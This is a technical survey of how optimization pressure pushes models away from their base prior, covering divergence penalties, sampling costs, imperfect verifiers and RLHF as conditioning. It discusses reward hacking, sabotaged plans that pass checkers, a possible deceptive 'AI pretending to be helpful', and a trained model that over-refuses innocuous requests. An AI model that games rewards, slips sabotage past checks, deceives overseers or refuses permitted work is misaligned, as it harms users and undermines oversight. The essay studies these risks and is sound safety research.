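Moving one run in a thousand onto the 2^-40 event gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1.1 million. Succeeding at the twenty-step plan every time gives nearly the same value, 1,048,575, although the KL divergence is 0.03 bits in the first case and 20 bits in the second. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much harder to evade with rare, extreme behavior than a KL penalty is.

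It also leads to a guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that measured and true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

with each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and measured reward follows a bell curve. Selecting the top fifth of outputs then raises measured reward by 1.4 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59. But if the selection is stricter than about the top 4%, or 4.6 bits, the formula no longer guarantees any gain.

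No selection method can avoid this problem entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a worst-case lower bound on the loss of true reward, which grows with the square root of the average probability ratio needed to reach good outputs. For the twenty-step plan, that ratio is 2^20. By this bound, a checker that is wrong about only one sample in a million can cause any method to lose about a quarter of the reward for success. The paper's cautious form of rejection sampling, which applies a chi-squared penalty, achieves the best possible worst-case performance up to constant factors.

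Others have built similar penalties into training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines chi-squared and KL penalties when training on preference data, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory to a broad family of divergences. Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, is not an improvement. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the optimized policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

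In tasks with many steps, what the penalty applies to also matters, because small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an insulin controller that saves money by giving slightly smaller doses. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of situation and action.

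In a simulation of this task, the base policy scored −72.6 (higher is better), and unrestricted training on the flawed reward scored −599. Training with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalizing situations and actions together gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In this simulation, the choice of what to penalize affected the score far more than the choice between KL and chi-squared.

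For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. In that test, the true reward was 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.8 with the KL penalty, 16.4 for the base model and 9.2 without any penalty. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

Another approach is to make the reward model more pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train it to fit human preferences while giving low scores to the outputs that best-of-N would choose. This is meant to penalize outputs that score well only because the data contain little information about them. On a summarization task, the method raised best-of-N's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

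Xu and colleagues then used the cautious reward model for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The resulting policy was far from the base model but performed about as well as leading methods or better. A large KL divergence is therefore not always a sign of reward hacking, and a strict KL limit can exclude good policies. Their theoretical guarantee still requires the preference data to cover the kind of outputs the policy produces.

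Rare failures may need separate training. Reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when that output appears in a sample, so it has little effect on one-in-a-million failures. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second model to find low-reward outputs, then reduce the probability of those outputs in the main model. In a small test with two-token outputs, they could calculate the exact probability of offensive language. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while their method kept reducing it with almost no loss of average reward.

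Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model to address the problem of simple behavior in new situations. They use an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation stays in the set, which is very likely with the right settings, a policy's KL divergence from the real people can't exceed its KL divergence from this cautious imitator. A KL budget would then rule out anything those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator because they had no practical way to compute it.

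## Whether improbable outcomes can be sampled at a bearable cost

Exact conditioning offers a stronger guarantee than a KL penalty, but it requires samples in which the improbable event occurs. Rejection sampling finds them by chance, and the compute it needs doubles with each bit of optimization. Sampling takes far less compute if a checker can judge unfinished plans. Usually a model has to learn to make these judgments, which is itself a form of amortization.

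### The price of a bit

If each draw from the prior succeeds with probability P(E), the first success takes 1/P(E) draws on average. An outcome worth k bits therefore takes 2^k draws. At a tenth of a cent per draw, the costs are as follows:

| Bits | Average draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $1 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | $1,049 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | $1.07 million |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | $1.10 billion |

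To have a 99% chance of at least one success, a planner needs about 4.6 times the average number of draws per success. If the price of a draw falls tenfold, the same budget can reach outcomes that are only 3.3 bits less probable. A better prior helps much more. If success requires twenty correct choices and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time instead of 50%, success takes about 27,000 draws on average instead of a million.

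### Selection and training

In *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, Wentworth applies this arithmetic to hiring. Finding someone with above-median math skills takes one bit of search. Also requiring above-median writing skills brings the total to about two bits, or slightly fewer because the skills are correlated. Wentworth estimates that testing everyone alive would provide only about 34 bits (33.2 for exactly ten billion people), so nobody can hire a person rarer than that.

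Training scales better than selection because the times needed to teach independent skills add up, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills. Wentworth suggests that schools and companies still mostly select because training needs a feedback loop, and therefore a test. Anyone who has a test can also use it to select, which probably takes fewer resources when only a few bits of selection are needed. A reader of the post proposes selecting for the traits that are hardest to teach and training the rest.

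The number of samples needed grows linearly only if there is feedback about each skill. In the simplest version of the twenty-step plan, the checker judges only finished plans, so it gives no feedback on individual choices. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025) point out in *BaNEL* that if every sample earns a reward of zero, the standard reinforcement learning update is also zero. Training is then random sampling until the first success.

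Lee and colleagues instead train a second model on failed attempts, then use it to discard similar new samples before they are checked. If the discarded region contains a share m of the prior probability and no successes, the success rate rises by a factor of 1/(1 − m). On several tasks with very rare rewards, this gave success rates up to several orders of magnitude higher than methods that reward novelty, with fewer checks. The method works only if failures have something in common, and a failed twenty-step plan rules out only that exact plan.

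Partial credit can reduce the number of draws needed from a million to about 4,000. Suppose a checker counts the right choices in each plan, and a model learns a separate probability for each choice. Among 2,000 draws from the prior, about 115 plans have at least 14 right choices, and in those plans each choice is right about 72% of the time. If the model adopts these probabilities, about 114 of its next 2,000 plans have at least 18 right choices. Training on those raises the probability that each choice is right to 91%, and about one plan in six is then entirely right.

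In *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability*, Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind. Their method gradually puts more weight on a numerical objective and fine-tunes the model on samples from each stage. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, even when the final distribution is exponentially far from the prior. The proof assumes that a model trained on m samples gives nearly every target output a probability within a polynomial factor of the correct one. Awasthi and colleagues call this assumption strong and leave open whether language models satisfy it. The assumption can't hold for the twenty-step plan with a yes-or-no checker, because no method finds that plan in so few guesses.

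### Drawing from a better distribution

Sometimes a planner wants an average over successful plans, such as their typical cost, rather than a single plan. Importance sampling estimates this average by drawing plans from a distribution other than the target and weighting each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs roughly 2^D draws, where D is the KL divergence, in bits, between the target and the sampling distribution. With many more draws the estimate is accurate, and with many fewer it is probably far off. The threshold is sharp when the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average. Exact conditioning on an event E is the ideal case for this, since the ratio is 1/P(E) for every outcome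 in E.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for such estimates to converge. For plain sampling from the prior, the number of draws times P(E) must grow without limit. Finding one working plan therefore takes fewer draws than measuring how rare working plans are. Estimating the success rate of the twenty-step plan to within about 10% takes around a hundred successes, or 100 million draws.

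When the ratio varies a lot, the KL divergence can badly understate the number of draws needed. The tilted distribution that succeeds half the time is only 9 bits from the prior, which suggests about 512 draws, but 512 draws would almost certainly all be failures. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule for sampling exactly from a tilted distribution, which is to keep every sample with the highest possible reward and keep others with a probability that falls exponentially with their shortfall. Here the rule keeps every success and about one failure in a million, so each accepted sample takes about 524,000 draws, half as many as exact conditioning.

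The variance of the weights, a common guide to sample size, can overestimate the number of samples needed. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and the target distribution raises the chance of the right choice at each step from 50% to 75%. The KL divergence is about 38 bits, which implies about 2^38 samples, give or take a factor of about 2^10 because the log-ratio varies by about ten bits. The variance implies about 2^64. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the variance can even be infinite when the KL divergence is finite.

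Sampling from a distribution closer to the posterior takes fewer draws. A model that got each of the twenty choices right 90% of the time would be about 3 bits from the posterior and would succeed about once in eight draws. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that a distribution D bits from the posterior succeeds on average at least once in 2^D draws. Weighting the successful draws then restores the relative probabilities that those plans had under the base model. In principle, the ratio bound therefore still holds when a trained model generates the plans, provided that there are enough draws and the trained model can still produce every successful plan that the base model can.

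### Checking each step

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a problem with the same structure as the twenty-step plan. Rejection sampling takes about a million complete plans, or 21 million steps. With a perfect checker for each step, the sampler can redraw a wrong choice immediately. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole plan takes 40 draws.

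If the checker can judge only finished plans, clever guessing hardly helps. A searcher that never repeats a failed plan still needs about 524,000 tries on average, which is half as many as rejection sampling needs.

The checker used by Botta and colleagues reports whether a partial plan can still succeed. A more informative quantity is how likely it is to succeed if the base model finishes it:

V(steps so far) = P(success | steps so far)

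This is the value function, the quantity missing from the token-by-token formula for the posterior. With it, a sampler can draw exact samples from the posterior, one token at a time.

Knowing only that success is possible isn't enough for that. Another plan might begin with a choice between A and B, where every continuation of A works but only one of the 2^19 continuations of B does, and that one contains sabotage that the checker misses. A sampler that merely avoids dead ends chooses B half the time and then has to complete the sabotaged plan. Exact conditioning would produce that plan about once in 524,000 draws. The sampler is fast, but it exceeds the ratio bound by a factor of about 260,000. The value function avoids this because it gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2^-19.

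Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the reduction in computation in terms of coverage, the largest factor by which the target distribution raises the probability of any outcome. This factor can be 2^20 for whole plans when it is only 2 for each step. Rejection sampling on whole plans would then need about 2^20 draws, while sampling with the true value function would need roughly 2 at each step.

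Some step checkers assess validity rather than the chance of success. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies learned verifiers that decide whether each step of an argument follows from the problem and the earlier steps. These verifiers help keep errors out of a proof, but a proof can consist of valid steps and still fail to reach the desired conclusion. Checking validity therefore reduces the computation needed for search only to the extent that validity predicts success.

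### Particles and search trees

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use estimates of the value function, which they call twists. Their method extends many partial texts, called particles, one token at a time. After each token, it reweights each particle by how much its estimated chance of success has changed, then resamples, copying promising particles and dropping poor ones. At the last step, the real checker replaces the estimate.

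With perfect twists, eight particles would need 160 step-draws for the twenty-step plan. At each step, about half would take a wrong turn and be replaced by copies of the others. The run fails only if all eight go wrong at the same step, which happens in about 7.5% of runs. With uninformative twists, the method amounts to eight ordinary draws.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model, looking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. These were so rare that rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, which corresponds to roughly 17 to 20 bits. Particles drawn from the base model eventually gave nearly exact samples. When the learned twists also adjusted the choice of each token, orders of magnitude fewer samples were enough, and copying particles made no visible difference, so most of the reduction came from what the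 twists had learned.

A tree search uses the same kind of estimate to choose which partial plan to extend, and it can return to a branch it set aside. It usually looks for the best plan instead of sampling from the posterior, so it loses the protection that comes from random choice. Zhao and colleagues show that always choosing the highest-valued token doesn't reproduce the posterior, even with perfect twists.

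Both methods need a value function that has been computed beforehand. One could estimate it by completing each partial plan many times, but even after a right first choice, only one completion in 524,000 succeeds. Comparing the two opening choices this way takes as much computation as solving the problem. A learned function avoids repeating that computation by generalizing from earlier attempts, which is called amortization. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained one network to guide a model toward many different endings and evaluated it on 2,000 of them. The search at the end relies on a trained component that can be wrong in unfamiliar cases, so it is not pure selection, though it may look that way.

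In some problems, it is also hard to predict the outcome until late in the process. Anil and colleagues studied a model that generates molecules by gradually removing noise, and measured how well partial results predicted whether a molecule would be stable. The partial results removed only about 2% of the initial uncertainty about stability halfway through, and about 37% with a quarter of the steps left. A particle method therefore has little basis for choosing among candidates during the first half of such a process.

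*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) argues that in newer image generators, the initial noise predicts the final image fairly well, while rewards have less influence on later steps. The method therefore uses more computation to find good starting points. Choosing the best of many random starts gave a limited improvement, and a guided search worked better.

### Imperfect step checkers

Small errors in a value function can build up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, where success means avoiding *c*. The posterior uses *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high after every *a*, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. The excess of *a*'s is smaller than ordinary random variation in a text of 100 letters, but nearly five times that variation in a text of 10,000, where the sampler's texts hardly overlap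 with typical draws from the posterior.

Another problem is that mistakes may be detected late. Suppose a checker detects each mistake in the twenty-step plan one step after it occurs. A sampler that can only start over would need about three million step-draws, while one that can erase the last two choices would need about 60.

Rohatgi and colleagues turn this idea into a sampler called VGB. At each point it either adds a step, with a probability based on the prior and the estimated value, or erases the latest one, with a probability based on the current value. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth and the final check is exact, the number of moves in one attempt grows roughly as the square of the plan's length. An attempt may stop at an unfinished plan, so the sampler may need up to about as many attempts as the plan has steps. The finished plans follow the posterior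 as closely as desired, despite the errors in the estimates.

Estimating values to within a constant factor is hard when the values are tiny. In the twenty-step plan, the value is about 0.000002 after a right first choice and zero after a wrong one, so an estimate accurate only to within 0.001 can't distinguish them. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler can succeed with only this kind of limit on absolute error.

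In experiments on small tasks with short outputs, VGB matched the correct distribution better than forward-only sampling on several of the tasks, though it usually needed more compute. When a language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of lengths from 92 to 70, but the two methods' errors in the distribution of test case types differed by less than the margin of error.

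Another option is to give the checker's score less weight. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) multiplies the prior by the score raised to a power α. If the logarithm of the score is off by at most δ, the probability of an output can be wrong by a factor of up to e^(2αδ). With δ = 0.1, the error can reach 22% at α = 1 and a factor of more than seven at α = 10. The paper recommends treating α as a measure of trust in the checker instead of always making it large.

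### When there is no shortcut

For some problems, drawing samples from a model is easy but conditioning them on a given outcome is probably infeasible. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of cryptography depends on them.

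The basic idea is a model that picks a random string s and outputs it together with f(s), where f is a one-way function. Sampling a pair takes one easy calculation. Conditioning on a particular value of f(s) requires finding a string that produces it, which is hard because f is one-way. Gupta and colleagues encode f(s) in the fine spacing of certain numbers, so that a reasonably small neural network can still represent the distribution accurately.

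If one-way functions exist, every algorithm for this kind of conditioning takes more than polynomial time on some models. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the time needed for conditioning can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. In that case, rejection sampling is close to the best general method, and particle methods need exponentially many particles.

Botta and colleagues reach similar conclusions for text. In one of their problems, any algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the text's length, because the model's behavior depends on a secret string that can be found only by guessing. Another problem is NP-hard even though the model gives every string a nonzero probability and answers are easy to check.

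These are worst cases, built so that an outcome gives no usable clue about its causes. In many real problems the outcome does give clues, and a base model may have learned them. The theorems rule out a method that is fast for every model and every condition, but they don't imply that conditioning on a working bridge design is as hard as breaking a cipher.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the question to training. Their measure of the base model is again coverage, with the best policy as the target. For training with a KL penalty of strength β and a maximum reward of R, the number of samples must be at least about

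min{ coverage, exp(R/β) }

This holds for any algorithm that can access the models only by sampling from them, even if it can also sample from the policies it is considering. For the tilted distribution that solves the twenty-step plan half the time, coverage is 2^19, so training needs about half a million samples. Training can need far fewer rewards than samples, which helps when each check is demanding, but it still has to draw all the samples.

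The proof covers a simple class of policies, which reweight the base model using fixed features of each response. Training a full neural network also changes the features and may carry over skills from other tasks. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step requires coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. In the twenty-step plan, that would reduce the factor from 2^19 to about 2.

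### How reliable the checker has to be

Even unlimited draws don't help if the checker passes too many failures. At 20 bits, a checker that wrongly passes one failed plan in 10,000 will pass about 105 failures for each real success, so less than 1% of the accepted plans work. The table gives the share that work for different checkers, assuming they pass every real success:

| False-positive rate | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
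|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 0.94% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 49% | 0.09% |
| 1 in a billion | >99.9% | 99.9% | 48% |

The checker's false-positive rate has to be well below the prior probability of success. Otherwise, the search also appears to need fewer draws than it does. With the first checker in the table, the first accepted twenty-step plan comes after about 9,900 draws instead of a million. An unexpectedly quick success is therefore a reason to suspect the checker. Wrongly rejecting good plans is less serious, since a checker that misses half of them only doubles the number of draws.

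Checking each step lowers the accuracy a checker needs, because a right choice at one step is common. If a step checker wrongly passes 1% of wrong choices, about 99% of the accepted choices are right, and 82% of completed twenty-step plans are entirely right. A checker for finished plans would need a false-positive rate of about one in five million to do as well. Two checks that each wrongly pass one failure in 10,000 will together pass one in 100 million if their errors are independent, but they are no better than one check if they pass the same failures.

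If the reliable checker takes a lot of time or compute, one that takes less can screen the samples first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a noisy reward model combined with a resource-intensive verifier, and bases its analysis on the probability that a sample with a given reward passes the verifier. If the reward model could select 1% of the samples and still keep half of the working twenty-step plans, the search would need twice as many draws but only about 21,000 verifications instead of a million.

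Best-of-N can fail even when the reward model is accurate on average. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base model is ε, its error on a single output with probability 1/N can be as large as ε√N, because such a rare output contributes little to the average. With ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, that is a full point on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to give a worthless output a perfect score. Best-of-N is likely to draw this output at least once and will then choose it.

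*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a similar construction to prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × ε√N. For the same ε, the shortfall is at least 0.05 at N = 1,000 and 0.17 at N = 10,000, so drawing more samples can eventually make the result worse.

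## How training a model to reach the outcome changes its behavior

Instead of searching through a million drafts for every twenty-step plan, developers can train the model until it usually gives the right plan in a single draw. Suppose the trained policy gets each choice right 99% of the time. One draw then succeeds 82% of the time. Each choice adds

0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.5) = 0.92 bits

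to the KL divergence from the prior, so the whole policy is about 18.4 bits away. The search cost is gone at the time of use, but nearly all of the 20-bit departure remains.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge distinguishes two kinds of optimization in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer searches for an answer each time it faces a problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves before each turn. An amortized optimizer learns from many problems and their solutions, then maps a new problem directly to an answer. Rejection sampling optimizes when a request arrives, while reinforcement learning optimizes during training. For image generators, Bhatnagar notes in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) that best-of-N takes about N times as much computation per image, while a trained model needs no extra computation per image.

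In a later version of the essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behavior. A chess program that searches needs only the rules to become arbitrarily strong. An amortized one would have to train on millions of games, and its behavior in new situations depends on how well its network generalizes. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best possible answer, while the amortized one would only match the distribution of answers in its data. If dangerous answers are rare in that distribution, more computation makes the amortized system safer. The main risk is then misgeneralization, in which the network wrongly gives dangerous behavior a high probability.

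Millidge concludes from this that a language model can't produce a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, even in theory, because its training data contains no such book. In this view, a better model would only reproduce present-day speculation more accurately. Hubinger and colleagues disagree because they treat the model as predicting the world behind its data, and a future textbook has some probability in that world. The disagreement is about what the model has learned, and the distinction between direct and amortized optimization doesn't settle it.

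One commenter objected that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". The posterior for the twenty-step plan is a distribution with all its probability on one plan, and a network could learn it from examples. A network could also learn the distribution of a superintelligence's actions from a dataset that shows all of them. Any limit on what an amortized system does must therefore come from its data or from how current networks generalize. A defender of the essay replied that its claim isn't empty, since it rules out the textbook from 2100.

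The objection is strongest for reinforcement learning, where the system generates its own data. As another commenter pointed out, extra computation mostly produces more experience in this setting. If exploration finds a harmful solution that earns a high reward, that solution enters the data, and the amortized policy learns to produce it.

Many systems also combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo used a learned network to guide its search, and *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* cites MuZero, a similar program, as a reason to see amortization as just one tool of optimization. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too, and acknowledges that an amortized network might learn to search internally. Millidge thinks a fixed number of layers makes this difficult, but a language model could also spread a search over many tokens by writing out intermediate steps.

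Whether a system searches during training or at run time doesn't determine how far its outputs depart from the prior. Rejection sampling is direct, meaning it searches at run time, but it never multiplies an output's probability by more than 1/P(E). The trained policy for the twenty-step plan is 18.4 bits from the base model, even though it is amortized, with the search done during training. Millidge's argument is a reason to expect a policy to stay near its training data, but that data no longer resembles the prior once training selects for reward.

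### The target of training with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty aims at the tilted distribution. To derive this, write P for the prior, Q for the policy and β for the weight of the penalty, and measure the KL divergence in nats. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) × [ r(x) − β ln(Q(x)/P(x)) ]

Because r(x) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

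= −β × Σ Q(x) × ln[ Q(x) / (P(x) × exp(r(x)/β)) ]

The products P(x) × exp(r(x)/β) add up to some number Z instead of one. Dividing them by Z turns them into the tilted distribution and leaves behind a constant:

= β ln Z − β × KL(Q ‖ tilted)

The policy Q affects only the last term, which is best when Q equals the tilted distribution. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) stresses that this term's divergence, between the policy and the tilted distribution, is different from the one in the penalty, which is between the policy and the prior. As training succeeds, the policy moves closer to the tilted distribution and further from the prior.

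With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, tilting multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). In logarithms,

log-odds after training = log-odds under the prior + 1/β

The table applies this to a task that the base model completes one time in five and to the twenty-step plan:

| β | Success, if the prior is 1 in 5 | Success, twenty-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.014% |
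| 0.1 | 99.98% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | >99.99% | 99.8% |

A model can perform almost perfectly on the easy task and still almost always fail the hard one under the same penalty. On the hard task, the model rarely succeeds when β is 0.1, but halving β to 0.05 makes success nearly certain.

Tilting changes only how probability is split between success and failure, so for any β above zero, any two working plans keep the same relative probability they had under the prior. When β is zero, every distribution over working plans earns the same reward, so the objective no longer preserves those ratios.

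Korbak and colleagues interpret the reward as evidence. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the target of training with β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. They distinguish two problems. Developers can choose a target that doesn't capture what they want, or the trained network can fail to match a good target.

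They also argue that matching a distribution explains the method's success better than maximizing reward does. Without the penalty, maximizing reward makes outputs collapse onto a few texts. Another training method, which isn't reinforcement learning, minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results. But their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain some facts, such as why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training in one set of experiments they cite.

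### Whether training amounts to conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether real training produces anything like this target. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback is well described as a predictive model that implements some conditional version of the base model's distribution. The main alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues reward, possibly by deception. If the hypothesis is true, operators can make the model safer by choosing a safer condition. If the model is an agent, it may keep pursuing its goal whatever the condition. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

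The derivation above describes only the outputs of an ideal policy on the training prompts. It doesn't determine how a network computes those outputs or what the network does on other prompts. An agent that had learned what earns reward could give the same outputs during training, so the derivation can't show whether training produces such an agent.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could turn a predictor into an agent. In one, the model already has some machinery for representing goals and plans, because it needs this to predict people. Training for helpfulness might start with a prediction of a very helpful agent, then discard everything except that agent's planning machinery, which would now choose the model's own actions. This assumes that the result depends heavily on the path training takes.

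In the other story, the path training takes matters little, and training favors whatever is simplest to encode. A prompt supplies the model's condition from outside, but a trained model has to store the condition in its weights. "Behave as this particular kind of helpful assistant" may take more information to store than a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the path matters, because training then starts from a model that is a predictor. Mixing ordinary prediction into the training, or adding a KL penalty, should help preserve the model's general predictive ability.

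Conditioning would not change the relative frequency of outputs that earn the same reward, so if training did change it, that would be one piece of evidence against the hypothesis. Models trained by reward often settle on one successful kind of output and stop producing others that are just as good. Hubinger and colleagues call this mode collapse, and give the example of a model trained to avoid harm that refuses even innocuous requests. They take it as a sign that trained models may differ from conditioned ones in other, more serious ways.

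Mode collapse rules out exact conditioning, but conditioning may still describe the model well. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how far the model can deviate from exact conditioning.

A more telling test would add information to the prompt that makes reward-seeking behavior out of place. A conditioned predictor should respond as the base model would given the same information and condition, so the behavior should stop. If it continued across many such changes, the model would look more like an agent. Tools for inspecting a network's internals could provide more direct evidence, for example by showing that it chooses outputs by estimating their reward.

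Some existing evidence fits both views. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models gained mostly from starting at a higher level, as one would expect if training reweights a better prior. Hubinger and colleagues accept that other theories might predict this too. They also doubt that the formal result covers training that stops early instead of using an explicit penalty, though they suspect the two behave similarly.

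Even if training always amounts to conditioning the model, developers may not know the condition. A reward for helpfulness fits both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful". As long as both give equally helpful outputs in training, the reward can't change the odds between them, so the prior determines those odds. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the condition more explicit by asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Failing that, they recommend capping the reward, which also limits how far the policy can move.

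### Incoherence and retraining

A policy obtained by conditioning on success can perform poorly even when the posterior is exact. In the mountain race, conditioning on success sent the runner over the ridge only 40% of the time, because the posterior was calculated as if later choices would follow the prior. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) named this problem predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. It makes a conditioned policy avoid plans that require several good choices in a row.

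Developers can reduce the problem by training the model on its own conditioned runs and then conditioning again. In the new data, every ridge run succeeds, while forest runs still succeed three times in four. The ridge's weight is 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and the forest's is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the runner now takes the ridge with probability 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47.

Karwowski and Douglas prove a general rule for settings where each action leads to a fixed next situation. After n rounds, the probability of a complete plan x is proportional to

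P(x) × P(E | x)^n

The rule makes the mountain race easy to calculate. The prior gives equal weight to the good ridge path, the chasm and two forest paths, and their chances of success are 1, 0, 3/4 and 3/4. After n rounds, the ridge therefore has a probability of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.75^n):

| Rounds | Chance of taking the ridge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 85% |
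| 2 | 0.47 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.54 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The chance that plan x would succeed n times in a row is P(E | x)^n, so n rounds of retraining are the same as conditioning once on n straight successes with the same plan. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, they are also the same as dividing β by n. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy if the prior gives every action some probability.

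When the twenty-step plan is the only option, retraining changes nothing, because each plan either always works or never does, and raising 1 or 0 to a power has no effect. Incoherence appears when there is a safer alternative. Suppose the planner first chooses between attempting the twenty-step plan and flipping a coin that gives success half the time, and the prior makes the two choices equally likely. After conditioning once, it attempts the plan about once in 524,000 runs, even though it would then complete the plan every time. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds in favor of the plan, so after twenty rounds in total it attempts the plan half the time. In practice, the early rounds would need enormous samples, because a route that never appears in the data can't become more common.

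The rule fails when actions have uncertain consequences. Suppose a gamble leads to certain success or certain failure with equal probability, while another action always leads to a situation with a 60% chance of success. Eight rounds of retraining reduce the probability of choosing the gamble from 50% to 19%. Conditioning on eight straight successes from the situation reached would raise it to 97%, because this assumes good luck in reaching the better situation. In Karwowski and Douglas's own counterexample, the two procedures give one action probabilities of 25/61 and 7/17, a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points.

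Retraining makes the planner more competent but weakens the protection that the prior provides. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains sabotage, and these plans always pass the check, while honest plans pass 90% of the time. After one round of conditioning, about 1.1 plans in a thousand contain sabotage. The share rises to half after 66 rounds and to 97% after 100. The ratio bound still applies, but to the much less probable event of passing the check 100 times in a row.

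Earlier work found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, tends to succeed in environments where the actions that look best if later play is random are also best if later play is optimal. Karwowski and Douglas connect this finding to incoherence, which does no harm in those environments. They leave the exact relationship for future work.

### Experiments with padlocks and tic-tac-toe

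Douglas and colleagues also studied a related problem that earlier researchers had named auto-suggestive delusion. A model that learns from experts with information it lacks comes to treat their actions as evidence about that information. When the model acts for itself, it treats its own guesses as the same kind of evidence. For example, a language model that is uncertain who wrote a paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat that guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with more confidence.

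To measure this, they trained a small model on a game with a padlock of 15 two-way switches. The correct positions of ten switches were fixed, and those of the other five varied randomly between games. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and always opened the lock. The model could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the other five. After flipping those five, it still predicted that the lock would open.

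The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labeled as failures. The divergence between its predictions about the lock opening and what happened fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because practice can't reveal a random code. A model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time, so nearly all of the first model's skill came from the experts.

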